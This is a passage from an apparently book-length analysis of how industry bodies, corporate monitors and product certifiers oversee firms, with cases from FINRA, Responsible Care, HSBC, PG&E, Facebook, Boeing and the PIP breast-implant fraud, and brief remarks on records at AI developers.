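The SEC had supervised NASD for more than half a century by then, but two academics noticed the pattern in public price data first. Once the SEC knew, however, it could force NASD to change how it was run.

### Stanford and Madoff

FINRA's members also included firms owned by Allen Stanford and Bernard Madoff, who ran two of the largest frauds in American history. Stanford sold about $7 billion of certificates of deposit from his bank in Antigua, and Madoff sent customers statements showing trades that never happened. After both schemes collapsed, FINRA's board asked a committee led by Charles Bowsher, a former head of GAO, to review what FINRA's examiners had missed.

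The committee reported in September 2009 that at least five sources had warned FINRA or its predecessor about Stanford's certificates between 2003 and 2005. The staff had doubted that certificates from a foreign bank counted as securities, so they also doubted that they had authority to investigate. The committee found that examiners had come across facts in Madoff's case that deserved more questions. But he ran the fraud through an investment advisory business, which FINRA had no authority to inspect.

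FINRA responded by creating an office to detect fraud and follow up tips, and training its examiners to look for fraud. It also sought authority over investment advisers, but Congress did not grant it. Lack of authority is a fair defence for missing Madoff's fraud, but a weaker one for missing Stanford's, because a FINRA member was selling the certificates to American customers. The SEC, which had authority over Madoff's advisory business, also missed his fraud despite detailed warnings, so a government supervisor can correct an industry body's bias and still be no better at detecting fraud.

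### Brokers with a record

FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary histories on a free website, BrokerCheck. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used these records to follow about 1.2 million financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7 percent of advisers had a record of misconduct, which included settled customer complaints as well as regulatory and criminal cases. At some of the largest firms, the share exceeded 15 percent.

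About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44 percent of those found work at another firm in the industry within a year. Their new employers tended to have worse records than the old ones. Advisers with a past offence were also five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct. Employers therefore punished misconduct fairly often, but other firms undid much of the punishment by hiring the advisers, and FINRA let most of them stay registered.

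FINRA can't simply bar all of these brokers, because a settlement doesn't prove that a broker broke a rule. The firm may have settled to avoid the cost of fighting the complaint. But a fivefold difference in risk would justify closer supervision, and FINRA has since moved toward it. Under rules from 2021, a firm must consult FINRA before taking on certain people with a recent criminal matter or several serious incidents on their record. Since 2022, FINRA has also been able to make a firm with an unusually bad history set aside money that it can't withdraw without permission. Egan, Matvos and Seru's data end too early to show whether these rules have helped.

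### Alpine Securities v. FINRA

Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm, argues that FINRA's power over its members is unconstitutional. A FINRA panel expelled the firm in March 2022 after finding that it had misused customers' money and securities, traded without permission and charged unreasonable fees (*Department of Enforcement v. Alpine Securities Corporation*, 2022). The panel also ordered Alpine to stop these practices and repay customers more than $2.3 million.

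Alpine appealed within FINRA and, in October 2022, sued it in federal court. In April 2023, FINRA began a second, faster proceeding to expel the firm. FINRA alleged that Alpine had disobeyed the order more than 35,000 times and had taken over $4 million in unreasonable charges, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*.

American courts let a private body help enforce federal law if a government agency supervises it closely enough. In November 2024, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the SEC's supervision of FINRA probably fell short in one respect, because FINRA could expel a firm, and so shut it out of its business, before the SEC had reviewed the case. The court barred FINRA from using the fast procedure to expel Alpine until the SEC had a chance to review the decision, but let the proceeding continue. One judge would have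 gone further, objecting that the SEC "does not control FINRA's investigations, its prosecutions, or its initial adjudications" (quoted in Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together*).

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on June 2, 2025. The same day, FINRA filed a rule change that delays a firm's expulsion until the SEC has finished its review or the 30 days for requesting one have passed. According to the Federal Register notice (2025), a firm that ignores its hearing or skips the internal appeal doesn't get this delay. Two days later, FINRA proposed letting its staff and panels postpone many other penalties so that members could ask the SEC to suspend them. Neither change guarantees barred individuals the automatic delay that expelled firms receive, although FINRA bars far more people than it expels firms.

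InvestmentNews' *Finra moves to boot Alpine Securities* (2025) reports that FINRA's internal appeals body upheld Alpine's expulsion in March 2025 but put it on hold for SEC review. Alpine applied for that review on April 7. The SEC repeatedly extended the deadlines for written arguments, most recently in its *Order Granting Third Motion for Extension of Time* (2025). As of June 2026, the docket in the SEC's *Administrative Proceeding File No. 3-22471* listed no decision, more than four years after the panel voted for expulsion. The court's safeguard, which protects innocent firms from ruin by a private body, also lets guilty firms stay in business for years.

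On April 23, 2026, Judge Beryl Howell dismissed Alpine's lawsuit. She held that FINRA is a private organization, so the president has no constitutional right to control its officers. She also held that FINRA doesn't have unchecked government power, because the SEC can change its rules and reverse its decisions. In Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*, Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer who represents brokers in similar cases, calls SEC review "symbolic at best" because the SEC relies on a record that FINRA has compiled. The appeals court's dissenting judge had made a related point about who controls the early stages of a case. Alpine's lawyer said the firm would appeal.

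Alpine's claim to a jury trial is unresolved. Howell ruled that Alpine must take it directly to a federal appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026). In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the SEC must go before a jury when it seeks fines for fraud. InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026) reports that another appeals court rejected a brokerage owner's argument that FINRA had no power over him because he had never registered, but raised doubts about deciding such cases without a jury. Boustead Securities and others have also sued in Delaware, arguing that a public complaint from FINRA can cut off a firm's business long before the SEC looks at it, according to Shumaker's *FINRA Under Fire* (2026).

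FINRA has meanwhile given members more say in its enforcement process. By June 2026 it was offering firms a meeting when a case first reached its enforcement staff, an update at least every 90 days and another meeting before the staff proposed formal charges. It had also started a pilot programme to encourage firms to report their own violations. Paul Eckert, a law professor, and Troy Paredes, a former SEC commissioner, reviewed the enforcement programme at FINRA's request. They recommended that FINRA consider alternatives to formal action where these would fix a problem or repay investors sooner. They based their advice on dozens of meetings and their own judgement, without analysing past cases. Cook welcomed the report and promised a public enforcement manual. These changes should make the process fairer to firms, but listening more closely to its members could also make FINRA too lenient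 with them, as NASD was with Nasdaq's dealers.

### Responsible Care, a code without penalties

The chemical industry also tried self-regulation, but its trade bodies had much less power over their members. In December 1984, gas from a plant run by an Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide killed thousands of people in Bhopal. Chemical companies feared that the public would blame the whole industry, much as nuclear operators had after Three Mile Island. Canadian producers started a programme called Responsible Care in 1985, and the main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in 1988.

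Members had to commit to a set of principles and to codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution, handling chemicals safely and talking to local residents. They assessed their own progress and reported it to the association. No outsider had to check these reports, and the association did not expel members that fell behind.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the toxic-release reports that American factories must file with the government, from 1987 to 1996, and gave more weight to more dangerous chemicals. Because large plants release more than small ones and some kinds of chemical production are dirtier than others, they estimated what a typical plant of each size and type would release and compared each company's plants with that figure. A plant that released 20,000 weighted pounds counted as dirty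 if a typical plant of its size and type released 10,000, even if a much bigger plant released 50,000.

Companies that joined Responsible Care tended to pollute more than others before joining. The whole industry was cutting its releases, but members did not improve faster than non-members, and King and Lenox found some evidence that they improved more slowly. Members could benefit from the programme's reputation whether or not they met its requirements. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), a later study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, estimated that from 1988 to 2001 members' plants released about 16 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than similar plants outside the programme.

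The same two economists found a very different result for accidents in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), which estimated that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by about 69 percent. This may be because an explosion is expensive for the company and widely publicized, whereas few people notice a slow decline in emissions. Both studies depend on comparing members with similar non-members, which are hard to find when companies choose whether to join. Still, the studies suggest that a voluntary code can help when companies already have their own strong reasons to follow it.

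The association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, changed the programme in the early 2000s. Members had to hire independent auditors to certify their management systems, at headquarters and at a sample of their plants, and to renew the certificate every three years. They also had to report measures of their safety and environmental performance for publication. The certificate covers a company's procedures for setting goals and correcting problems, but it doesn't limit the company's emissions. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, as a factory in Gujarat did before the experiment there.

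Like Responsible Care's certification, ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, requires outside audits of procedures. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found in *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005) that American plants certified under ISO 14001 reduced their pollution more than comparable plants without the certificate. This makes it plausible that certification strengthened Responsible Care, but the study did not test that program, and laws and technology were also changing at the time.

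### Membership, expulsion and a government override

A chemical company could leave Responsible Care and keep making chemicals. Membership in the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, is also voluntary. A brokerage firm that leaves FINRA has to give up nearly all its business with the public, so it can't escape an investigation by resigning.

This also makes expulsion a serious threat. The chemical association could at most have taken away a company's right to use its name and logo, and it had reason not to, because each expulsion would have meant losing a fee-paying member and drawing attention to the industry's problems. The threat can still matter in a voluntary programme. Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four such programmes in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003). Responsible Care attracted the more polluting companies in its industry, but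 a forestry programme that had expelled members for breaking its rules did not.

Compulsory membership and the power to expel members would be dangerous if nobody oversaw the industry body. Nasdaq's dealers used their influence over NASD to protect their own profits and harass smaller competitors. The SEC could order NASD to reform, and it can overturn an unjust expulsion. No agency had comparable authority over Responsible Care. INPO falls between NASD and Responsible Care, because it can't close a plant itself but can rely on the NRC to do so.

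## What does an outside monitor achieve after a company has broken the law?

FINRA can close a dishonest brokerage firm, but prosecutors rarely want to destroy a large bank or aircraft maker, because innocent employees and customers would suffer, as Andersen's collapse showed. Prosecutors or a judge can instead appoint a monitor, an outsider who checks whether the company is carrying out its promised reforms and reports back to them.

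Many monitors work under a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA). Prosecutors file a criminal charge but put it on hold while the company admits the facts, pays a penalty and promises reforms. They drop the charge if the company keeps its promises, usually for about three years. Otherwise, they can take the company to court and use its admissions against it. Under a non-prosecution agreement (NPA), prosecutors promise not to pursue the case as long as the company meets the agreement's terms.

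A judge can also impose a monitor as a condition of probation after a conviction. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, uses a milder version in its settlements: an outside assessor who examines the company every two years.

| | Who chooses the outsider | Who receives the reports | What a breach can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor under a DPA or NPA | Prosecutors, usually from candidates the company proposes | Prosecutors and the company | A longer agreement or a prosecution |
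| Monitor during probation | The judge, or prosecutors with the judge's approval | Prosecutors, the company and often the judge | Stricter conditions or a new sentence |
| FTC assessor | The company, subject to the FTC's approval | The company and the FTC, in some cases only if the FTC asks | Civil penalties |

### From nomination to final certificate

In 2007 Chris Christie, then the chief federal prosecutor in New Jersey, chose his former boss, John Ashcroft, to monitor the medical device maker Zimmer. The job was worth up to $52 million to Ashcroft's firm. After an outcry, the Justice Department issued guidance in March 2008 requiring a committee of prosecutors to consider each candidate.

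*Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (Galeotti, 2025) describes how the Criminal Division, which handles many of the largest corporate cases, currently selects monitors. The company proposes three to five candidates and says which one it prefers. Prosecutors interview them all and can ask for others. A standing committee that includes an ethics official then reviews the prosecutors' choice. Candidates must have had no ties to the company for two years, and the company must promise not to hire the monitor for two years afterwards. The two sides aim to finish within 60 business days.

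Unlike an auditor, a monitor can't hope to be rehired by the same client next year. But monitors may want to work for other companies in trouble, and a company is unlikely to nominate someone known for being harsh.

Suppose a maker of hospital scanners has admitted bribing officials abroad. Its monitor first writes a work plan listing the countries to visit and the payments to test. The company's agreement with the authorities normally gives the monitor access to staff, premises and any records that legal privilege doesn't protect. The monitor interviews salespeople, traces a sample of commissions from the first request to the bank transfer, and reports what went wrong. It might recommend that someone outside the sales department approve every commission.

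The company usually has to adopt each recommendation or propose another way to reach the same goal. If the company and the monitor can't agree, prosecutors decide whether the company's refusal was reasonable. On later visits, the monitor tests whether the new approval step works. At the end, the monitor certifies that the compliance programme is reasonably designed and carried out to prevent the same crime, or explains why it is not. The company's leaders also sign a certificate, and prosecutors then decide whether the company has met its terms.

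The company pays for the monitor's work. Nobody publishes a full list of fees, but some have become public through disputes. In 2013, Apple complained that the monitor a judge had appointed in its e-book pricing case charged $1,100 an hour and had billed $138,432 for his first two weeks. The company's employees also spend time on interviews and on fixing problems.

A company may be reluctant to dispute a monitor's bill, because the monitor's opinion may affect whether it faces prosecution. GAO's *Corporate Crime* (2009) recommended that the Justice Department explain its role in such disputes more clearly. Under the 2025 memo, every new agreement with a monitor must cap hourly rates, and prosecutors must approve a cost estimate before each phase. The company, the monitor and prosecutors must also meet at least twice a year. These rules protect companies from high monitoring costs, but they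 also let prosecutors who want a quick or cheap review limit what the monitor examines.

### HSBC

The British bank HSBC agreed in December 2012 to pay $1.9 billion and fix its anti-money-laundering controls, according to American Banker's *HSBC monitor report will remain sealed, appeals court rules*. Mexican drug traffickers had moved at least $881 million through the bank. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Second Circuit Court of Appeals Blocks Release of HSBC Monitor Report* identifies the monitor as Michael Cherkasky, head of the compliance firm Exiger. His team could question staff and examine records across the bank worldwide, subject to local secrecy laws.

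The monitor's first annual report ran to about 1,000 pages. In April 2015 Judge John Gleeson, who was overseeing the agreement, told the government to file it with the court, which it did under seal. That December, Hubert Dean Moore, an HSBC mortgage customer from Pennsylvania, asked for a copy to find out whether the bank still had problems. Gleeson ordered the release of a redacted version in January 2016, and both the government and the bank appealed (Cleary Gottlieb, 2017). They argued that releasing the report would make employees less frank with the monitor and could help criminals find weak points in the bank's controls.

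They won in July 2017. The appeals court held that the report was not a "judicial document" because it had no bearing on any decision the court had to make. It also held that Gleeson had intruded on the prosecutors' role by supervising the agreement, according to Justia's *United States v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A* (2017). Judges therefore have little power to check a DPA while it is running.

Investors learned a little anyway, because HSBC had to tell them about serious risks. In early 2016 it disclosed that the monitor had significant concerns about how slowly the bank was improving and had found instances of potential financial crime. University of Virginia School of Law's *Second Circuit Ruling on HSBC Deferred-Prosecution Agreement Suggests Judges Are Potted Plants* also notes that the bank had acknowledged serious, continuing problems.

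Prosecutors nevertheless dropped the charge when the five-year agreement ended in December 2017. Documents leaked to journalists in 2020 showed that HSBC had moved millions of dollars for a pyramid scheme in 2013 and 2014, after it had learned of the fraud allegations. The monitor had enough access to find serious faults. But without the monitor's reports, outsiders can't judge whether the bank had fixed those faults by the time the agreement ended.

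### PG&E

In 2010 a gas pipeline belonging to the Californian utility PG&E exploded in San Bruno and killed eight people. A jury convicted the company in 2016 of breaking pipeline safety rules and obstructing the investigation. In January 2017 a judge fined it $3 million and put it on probation for five years, with a monitor. The monitor was Mark Filip, a former deputy attorney general who worked at the law firm Kirkland & Ellis.

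The monitor focused first on PG&E's gas pipelines, but the company's power lines caused the next disasters. PG&E's equipment started several of the fires that struck northern California in October 2017. In November 2018, a worn hook on one of its transmission towers broke and started the Camp Fire, which destroyed most of the town of Paradise and killed 85 people. PG&E later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter.

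Judge William Alsup, who had taken over the case, extended the supervision to wildfires. In January 2019 he proposed that PG&E inspect its whole grid and remove every tree that could fall on a line in high winds. The company replied that this could cost $75 billion to $150 billion. Alsup instead ordered it to obey state law on trees near power lines and to follow its own wildfire plan. He barred it from paying dividends until it did. The monitor's team went out to check and found that contractors had missed many dangerous trees.

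Much of this happened in public, unlike at HSBC. Alsup sent PG&E written questions after major fires and put its answers on the court record. After the Zogg Fire killed four people in 2020, PG&E disclosed that the tree suspected of causing the fire had not been cut down, even though a contractor might have marked it for removal two years earlier.

The judge still concluded that the supervision had failed. When probation ended in January 2022, Alsup wrote that PG&E had started at least 31 wildfires while on probation, killing 113 people, and called the company a "continuing menace to California". Federal law limits probation for such a crime to five years, so he could not keep supervising PG&E.

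PG&E had neglected trees and old equipment for years before the monitor arrived, and drought made every spark more dangerous. Even a perfect monitor could not have rebuilt more than 100,000 miles of power lines in five years. Supervision may have made PG&E somewhat safer, but nobody knows how many fires the company would have caused without it. It did not make PG&E safe, even though a judge could threaten the company with further punishment and the monitor could inspect its lines in person.

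### Facebook

The FTC alleged in 2011 that Facebook had shared information it had told users they could keep private. Under the settlement, which became final in 2012, Facebook had to run a privacy programme and have an outside assessor review it every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose PwC, which concluded in each of its first three reports that the privacy controls were working well enough to give reasonable assurance.

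During the period that the second report covered, the researcher Aleksandr Kogan collected data through a personality quiz on Facebook. About 300,000 people installed it, but the app could also collect their friends' data, so it reached as many as 87 million people. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook learned of this from a newspaper article in December 2015. PwC's third report covered the two years to February 2017 but raised no alarm. The scandal broke in March 2018.

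The FTC's 2019 complaint against Facebook helps explain how the company could get a clean report. The controls on outside app developers that Facebook described to its assessor, PwC, did not include vetting developers before giving them access to people's data. Facebook relied mainly on making developers accept its rules and on enforcing those rules afterwards, which it did inconsistently. An assessor could confirm that every developer had accepted the rules and still miss that the rules offered little protection. PwC's published reports were heavily redacted, so it is hard to tell how far PwC tested the enforcement.

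The arrangement had other weaknesses. Facebook chose and paid the assessor, and it had to hand over reports after the first only when the FTC asked. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty and accept stricter terms. Its assessor now must gather and test evidence independently and may not rely mainly on what managers say. The FTC can also remove the assessor, and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, must personally certify compliance.

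In 2023 the FTC reported that the new assessor had found significant gaps and weaknesses in Facebook's privacy programme. The stricter terms probably helped the assessor find them, but the new order also gave Facebook more requirements that it could fail to meet.

### Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States because two of its employees had misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the 737 MAX, about the plane's flight-control software. The same day, prosecutors and Boeing filed a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) in which the company admitted responsibility.

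Prosecutors did not require Boeing to have a monitor, reasoning that few employees had taken part in the misconduct and that senior managers had not helped with it. Instead, Boeing reported on its own progress to prosecutors for the next three years.

In January 2024, two days before the agreement's term was due to end, a panel the size of a door blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died, but investigators found lax controls in Boeing's factories, according to Claims Journal (2025). On May 14, prosecutors told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to set up and enforce an adequate anti-fraud programme. The Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company* lists the dates of this and later steps in the case.

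Boeing then agreed to plead guilty and accept a monitor. Under the proposed agreement, Boeing could strike out one of six candidates, and prosecutors would choose the monitor from the rest. The monitor would report to prosecutors. Boeing would violate its probation if it failed to hire a monitor, but not if it ignored the monitor's recommendations, because prosecutors wanted to enforce those themselves.

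Relatives of the crash victims objected, pointing out that the department had been supervising Boeing since 2021 without success. They wanted the court to choose the monitor and receive the monitor's reports. Prosecutors replied that they had long experience with monitors. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order* (2024), Judge Reed O'Connor sided with the relatives on this point and rejected the plea. He wrote that "the Government's attempt to ensure compliance has failed" and that the agreement wrongly sidelined the court. He also objected to a clause under which prosecutors would choose the monitor in keeping with the department's commitment to diversity and inclusion, because he thought it would bring race into the decision.

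The department could have gone to trial or negotiated a plea that gave the judge more control. In May 2025, under a new administration, it instead signed an NPA with no monitor and no guilty plea. According to Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), Boeing had to:

- pay another $243.6 million fine, as large as the one it had paid in 2021
- pay $444.5 million to the victims' families
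- spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety by the end of the agreement
- hire an "independent compliance consultant" for the agreement's two-year term, which prosecutors can extend by up to a year
- have its chief executive and its chief compliance officer certify at the end that it had met its compliance duties

Prosecutors said that Boeing had made meaningful improvements and that the FAA was watching it more closely. The consultant, like a monitor, reports to the government and can recommend changes, but Boeing chooses the consultant.

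A judge does not have to approve an NPA, but prosecutors needed O'Connor's permission to drop the charge they had filed. He reluctantly gave it on November 6, 2025. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), he noted that the department had until recently insisted that Boeing could not reform itself without a monitor. He wrote that the new deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" for the safety of the flying public, and called the department's fear of losing at trial "unserious", since Boeing had signed a confession. But the law did not let him refuse merely because he disagreed with the prosecutors' view of the public interest.

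O'Connor overstated Boeing's influence under the rejected plea. He wrote that it gave Boeing a veto over the government's choice, but Boeing could have removed only one of the government's six candidates. That is much less influence than a company has when it picks the consultant itself.

The families appealed. In March 2026 the Fifth Circuit appeals court held that prosecutors had consulted them properly and that it had no power to review the dismissal itself (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026). In May it refused to rehear the case. Prosecutors can still revive the charge if they decide that Boeing has broken the new agreement.

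The department addressed that agreement to several lawyers, including Mark Filip, who had been the monitor at PG&E. Such moves are common in a small field. Experienced monitors know what prosecutors expect, which makes them useful to companies as well.

### Fewer monitors since 2025

The Boeing deal came 17 days after the May 2025 memo on monitors, which told prosecutors to weigh four things before imposing one:

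- how likely the company is to commit another crime that would significantly harm US interests
- whether a regulator can provide enough oversight
- how good the compliance programme and culture are at the time of the agreement
- whether the company has tested its controls and can keep testing them

Prosecutors must also weigh a monitor's benefits against the expense and disruption, which was already the department's policy in 2008.

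The memo's guidance on regulators is hard to reconcile with the outcome at Boeing. It says that prosecutors can do without a monitor if a regulator's oversight is sufficient, but that a company's record of crime under the same regulator may be a reason to impose one. Boeing had admitted deceiving the FAA, yet prosecutors then relied partly on the FAA's oversight. Prosecutors could answer that the FAA had become much stricter since the door panel blew out.

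The memo also argues that a monitor may add little because executives must certify, under penalty of law, that the compliance programme works. The threat of punishment gives them a reason to check. But the government has seldom punished executives for false certifications under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and a chief executive can sign honestly without knowing about a fault that a monitor would have found.

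The department also reviewed every existing monitorship, according to Mondaq's *Think compliance got easier*. Compliance Week's *Assessing the impact of the DOJ's monitorship policy six months in* (2025) reports that the department ended some early and kept others. One that ended early was at Glencore, a commodities group that had pleaded guilty in 2022 to bribery and price manipulation.

A policy of March 10, 2026, applied a similar approach to nearly all the department's corporate criminal cases. Companies that report their own crimes and cooperate fully will not get a monitor, according to Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). "Near miss" companies usually avoid one too. These cooperate fully and repair the damage but don't qualify for the best terms, for example because they came forward too late. They get a non-prosecution agreement of less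 than three years and a fine 50 to 75 percent lower, unless the case is particularly bad, according to A&O Shearman's *US DOJ releases new uniform corporate enforcement policy*. Prosecutors keep their discretion in other cases, and the policy does not cover antitrust crimes (Foley's *DOJ Announces First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*).

The policy may lead companies to report more of their own crimes, since a company that fears a monitor has a reason not to. Prosecutors will also rely more on what companies say about their own reforms, though they plan to do more of the checking themselves. In October 2026, Appel (2026) reported in *Whistleblower program coming to DOJ's fraud division, McDonald says in memo* that the Justice Department's Corporate Enforcement Section would oversee companies' compliance with their criminal settlements. Prosecutors are independent of the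 company, but they have other cases and seldom have the time or technical staff to spend months inside one business.

On December 3, 2026, the department told prosecutors how to judge compliance programmes at companies that develop or use AI, which it now calls "Super Intelligence" (Department of Justice (2026)). Prosecutors weigh the quality of a compliance programme when they decide on charges, penalties and monitors, so the guidance could affect all three. According to Robinson (2026), they should ask whether a company's records reliably show what people told an AI system to do and what it did. The questions include whether independent staff could rebuild an AI agent's actions across several systems, and whether it was reasonable for the company to choose a service that keeps no copies of prompts and answers.

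The guidance creates no new legal duties and doesn't require any particular kind of record. It warns that telling an AI system to "follow the law" does not by itself make a compliance programme effective. A monitor at an AI developer would also depend on records of what the developer's systems had done, because even full access to staff and premises might not reveal this.

### Do monitored companies reoffend less?

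Nobody knows what outside monitors achieve. GAO (2009) examined 152 deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements. It found that the Justice Department had no performance measures for their effects, according to the abstract in NCJRS Virtual Library's *Corporate Crime* (2009). The department could count agreements and penalties but could not say whether the agreements reduced crime. No good public estimate of the effect of monitors has appeared since.

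Public Citizen's *Soft on Corporate Crime* (2019) argues that these agreements fail to deter repeat offenders. The department's own figures offer some support for this. In 2021 Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, said that 10 to 20 percent of its significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with it before. But that figure includes companies with and without monitors. Some are also groups with hundreds of thousands of employees, where two unrelated crimes over 20 years would not be surprising.

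Simply comparing companies that had monitors with those that didn't would also be misleading. Prosecutors are supposed to assign monitors to the companies most likely to offend again, which makes monitors look less effective than they are. A good monitor also uncovers violations that would otherwise have stayed hidden, so the number of recorded offences can rise while the company improves.

Supporters of monitors often cite Siemens, the German engineering group, which pleaded guilty in 2008 after paying bribes around the world. Theo Waigel, a former German finance minister, monitored it for four years, and its compliance programme became a model for other companies. But Siemens had replaced its chief executive and many senior managers before Waigel arrived, so it may already have been ready to change. PG&E's monitor found faults that the company was slow or unable to repair. Monitors may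 therefore help most where new managers already want to reform the company and need someone to tell them what is still wrong.

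## When can a safety certificate on a product be trusted?

A product certifier does its main work before the product is used, whereas a monitor arrives after a company has broken the law. The certifier examines a few samples, a design or a factory, and buyers then rely on its mark for thousands of copies it never saw. Several of the worst certification failures have involved products that differed from what the certifier examined.

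### American testing laboratories

Insurers paid for the first American laboratory of this kind. In 1893 they sent William Merrill, a young electrical engineer, to Chicago, where the scale of the electric lighting at the World's Fair frightened them. The following year he opened the small laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Insurers had good reason to want honest results because they had to pay for fires. Over the next few decades, fees from manufacturers replaced the insurers' money.

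Suppose a company wants to sell an electric heater for warehouses. A laboratory tests samples against a published standard. Engineers might block the airflow, pull on the cord and check that the heater switches itself off before it gets too hot. If the samples pass, the laboratory records how the heater is built and lets the company use its mark. An inspector visits the factory before the first heater goes on sale and periodically afterwards to check that the heaters being made match the samples that passed. Without these visits, the company could submit a sample with a good thermostat and then use a cheaper one in the heaters it sells.

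The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, decides which laboratories' certification marks to accept. Its standards require one of these marks on 39 types of product used in workplaces, according to OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Employers are responsible for complying, because OSHA has no authority over manufacturers. If an OSHA inspector finds an unmarked heater in a warehouse, the warehouse owner may pay a penalty, so manufacturers' customers insist on the mark.

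To be recognized by OSHA, a laboratory must be independent of the companies that make the products and the employers that use them. OSHA usually assesses the laboratory on site, invites public comments, and recognizes it only for particular test standards. The laboratory must apply for renewal every five years, and OSHA audits it regularly between renewals. OSHA can also withdraw recognition, as it did from Applied Research Laboratories in 2008 (ISHN, *OSHA revokes ARL's status as a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory*, 2008).

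Laboratories compete for clients. OSHA advises manufacturers to ask one or more of them for a price and a timetable, and does not rank the laboratories it recognizes. The manufacturer therefore chooses and pays the laboratory that checks its product, an arrangement that made auditors more lenient in Gujarat and elsewhere. A detailed test standard that neither the laboratory nor its client can change leaves less room for leniency in the test, but it doesn't make the factory visits rigorous.

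For years, some laboratories arranged those visits in advance. One of them, FM Approvals, says it did so "for courtesy and logistical reasons". In October 2019 OSHA issued a directive requiring visits without warning, which FM Approvals expected to take effect a year later (*OSHA mandates unannounced audits*, 2020). FM Approvals planned to make surprise visits only for products that OSHA's rules covered. In May 2020, because of the pandemic, OSHA's *Temporary Revision to Policy Impacting Factory Surveillance for Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories* (2020) let laboratories inspect factories by video, on condition that someone visited each one in person within three months of the policy's end.

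### The European route

EU law states essential requirements in general terms, for example that a medical device must not endanger patients when doctors use it as intended. European standards bodies then write *harmonised standards* that give the technical detail. Authorities presume that a product built to such a standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer may use another method, but must then show that it works equally well.

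The CE mark is always the manufacturer's own declaration. For many low-risk products, the manufacturer also does the checks itself. Riskier products need an assessment by a notified body, a private organization designated by an EU member state. OSHA does not accept the CE mark as evidence of safety in American workplaces.

| | US: electrical equipment for workplaces | EU: high-risk medical devices |
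|---|---|---|
| Who requires the check | OSHA, through its rules for employers | EU law |
| Who writes the detailed standard | Private standards bodies | European standards bodies |
| What the certifier examines | Samples and the factory | The design file, the quality system and the factory |
| Who authorizes the certifier | OSHA | A national authority |
| Who chooses and pays the certifier | The manufacturer | The manufacturer |

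Certifiers in many other fields need accreditation, which is formal recognition that they are competent and independent. Each EU country has a single national accreditation body, so certifiers can't choose a more lenient one at home. These bodies also evaluate one another. Manufacturers have more choice, since they can hire a notified body in another member state if it covers their kind of product.

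### Poly Implant Prothèse

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of silicone breast implants, chose the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. TÜV approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, PIP also needed a certificate for the design. The design it submitted on February 25, 2004 specified a medical gel from the American company NuSil, and TÜV certified the design 19 days later.

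By then PIP had been using an unapproved industrial silicone for more than a year. Up to 400,000 women in as many as 65 countries may have received its implants, according to Crown Office Chambers' *Success for women affected by PIP implants in recent French Court ruling*.

TÜV gave advance notice of all eight of its visits to the factory between 1998 and 2008 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017*, 2017). This gave PIP's staff time to hide the unapproved gel. The staff also deleted purchases of the gel from the company's computer records.

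But PIP did not falsify its records of NuSil gel. The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, reports that PIP's purchases of the gel fell sharply from 2002 and that it bought none in 2004. PIP made about 20,000 of the implants that year, as many as in the previous three years. Like Iraq's nuclear declarations, PIP's purchasing records were accurate about the items they listed but left out others. An auditor could have found the fraud by comparing the gel bought with the implants made. NuSil could have confirmed how much gel it had delivered, much as a bank could have exposed Wirecard.

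French health inspectors discovered the unapproved gel in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. Courts convicted its managers of fraud and aggravated deception. The company had no money left to compensate its victims, so many of them sued TÜV.

### What the courts expected of TÜV

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, claimed €40,000 from TÜV. The lower German courts rejected her claim, holding that announced visits were enough as long as nothing looked suspicious. Germany's highest civil court then asked the EU's Court of Justice what a notified body had to do.

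The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read a manufacturer's business records. But they did have to stay alert, and if there was evidence that a device might break the rules, they had to take all necessary steps to find out whether it still deserved its certificate. The court also held that notified bodies do this work to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when patients could claim compensation. DW's *German firm 'not liable' over leaky breast implants* (2017) reports that the German court rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017.

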